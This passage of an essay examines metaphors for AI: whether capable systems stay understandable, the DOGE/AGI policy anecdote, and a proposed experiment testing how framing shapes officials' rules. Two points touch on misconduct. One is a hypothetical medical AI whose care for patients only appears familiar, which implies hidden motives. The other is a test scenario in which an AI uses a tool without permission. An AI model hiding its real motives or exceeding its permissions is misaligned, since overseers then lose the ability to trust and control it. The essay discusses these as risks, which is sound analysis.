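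The work on persona features and on AlphaZero's chess concepts suggests that understanding at least some parts of an unfamiliar system is less hopeless than the argument implies. But Pachocki's worry about strong optimization is close to Benson-Tilsen's worry about new ways of thinking. Both expect that people who understand a system's character today may no longer understand it as the system becomes more capable.

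A partly human-like system could therefore have both problems. How bad that is depends on which parts are human-like. An AI with strange methods and a stable, familiar concern for patients would be much safer than one with familiar methods and a concern for patients that only looks familiar. In ordinary use, doctors might well trust the second more, because they could follow its reasoning about drugs and would assume they understood its motives too.

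### Whether metaphors change policy

If people choose the wrong picture, they may make bad decisions even before any superintelligence exists. Matthijs Maas, in a 2023 review of analogies for AI, and Melanie Mitchell, in a 2024 essay on AI's metaphors, argue that the comparisons people use affect how they treat and regulate the technology. This is plausible, but it is easier to find officials using a metaphor than to show that they would have decided differently without it.

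As a recent example, Farrell and Shalizi write that claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI) were "seemingly one influence" on the Trump administration's cuts to the federal bureaucracy. Shortly after the 2024 election, one of them asked a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project, whether firing many experts would harm national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. Farrell and Shalizi also quote Dean Ball, who later became the main drafter of the administration's AI plan, imagining millions of AI agents carrying out a leader's orders in unison.

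These statements show that people near the decision used the idea to justify the cuts, but not that the idea caused them. The same people might have wanted a smaller government anyway, and Farrell and Shalizi acknowledge many overlapping causes. The evidence that pictures influence expectations is somewhat better. In Barrett and Keil's experiment, people who retold stories about the computer Uncomp made it more human than the stories had. But a change in how people remember a story is weak evidence that pictures change the laws people write.

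Researchers could test the effect on policy more directly. They could give officials reports of an incident in which an AI used a tool without permission, varying only whether the report calls the system an employee, an alien mind or a software product, and then compare the rules each group proposes. The test should also include the critics' own metaphors. An official who thinks of a model as a library might write good rules about copyright and accuracy but forget to ask who can stop the model halfway through a task.
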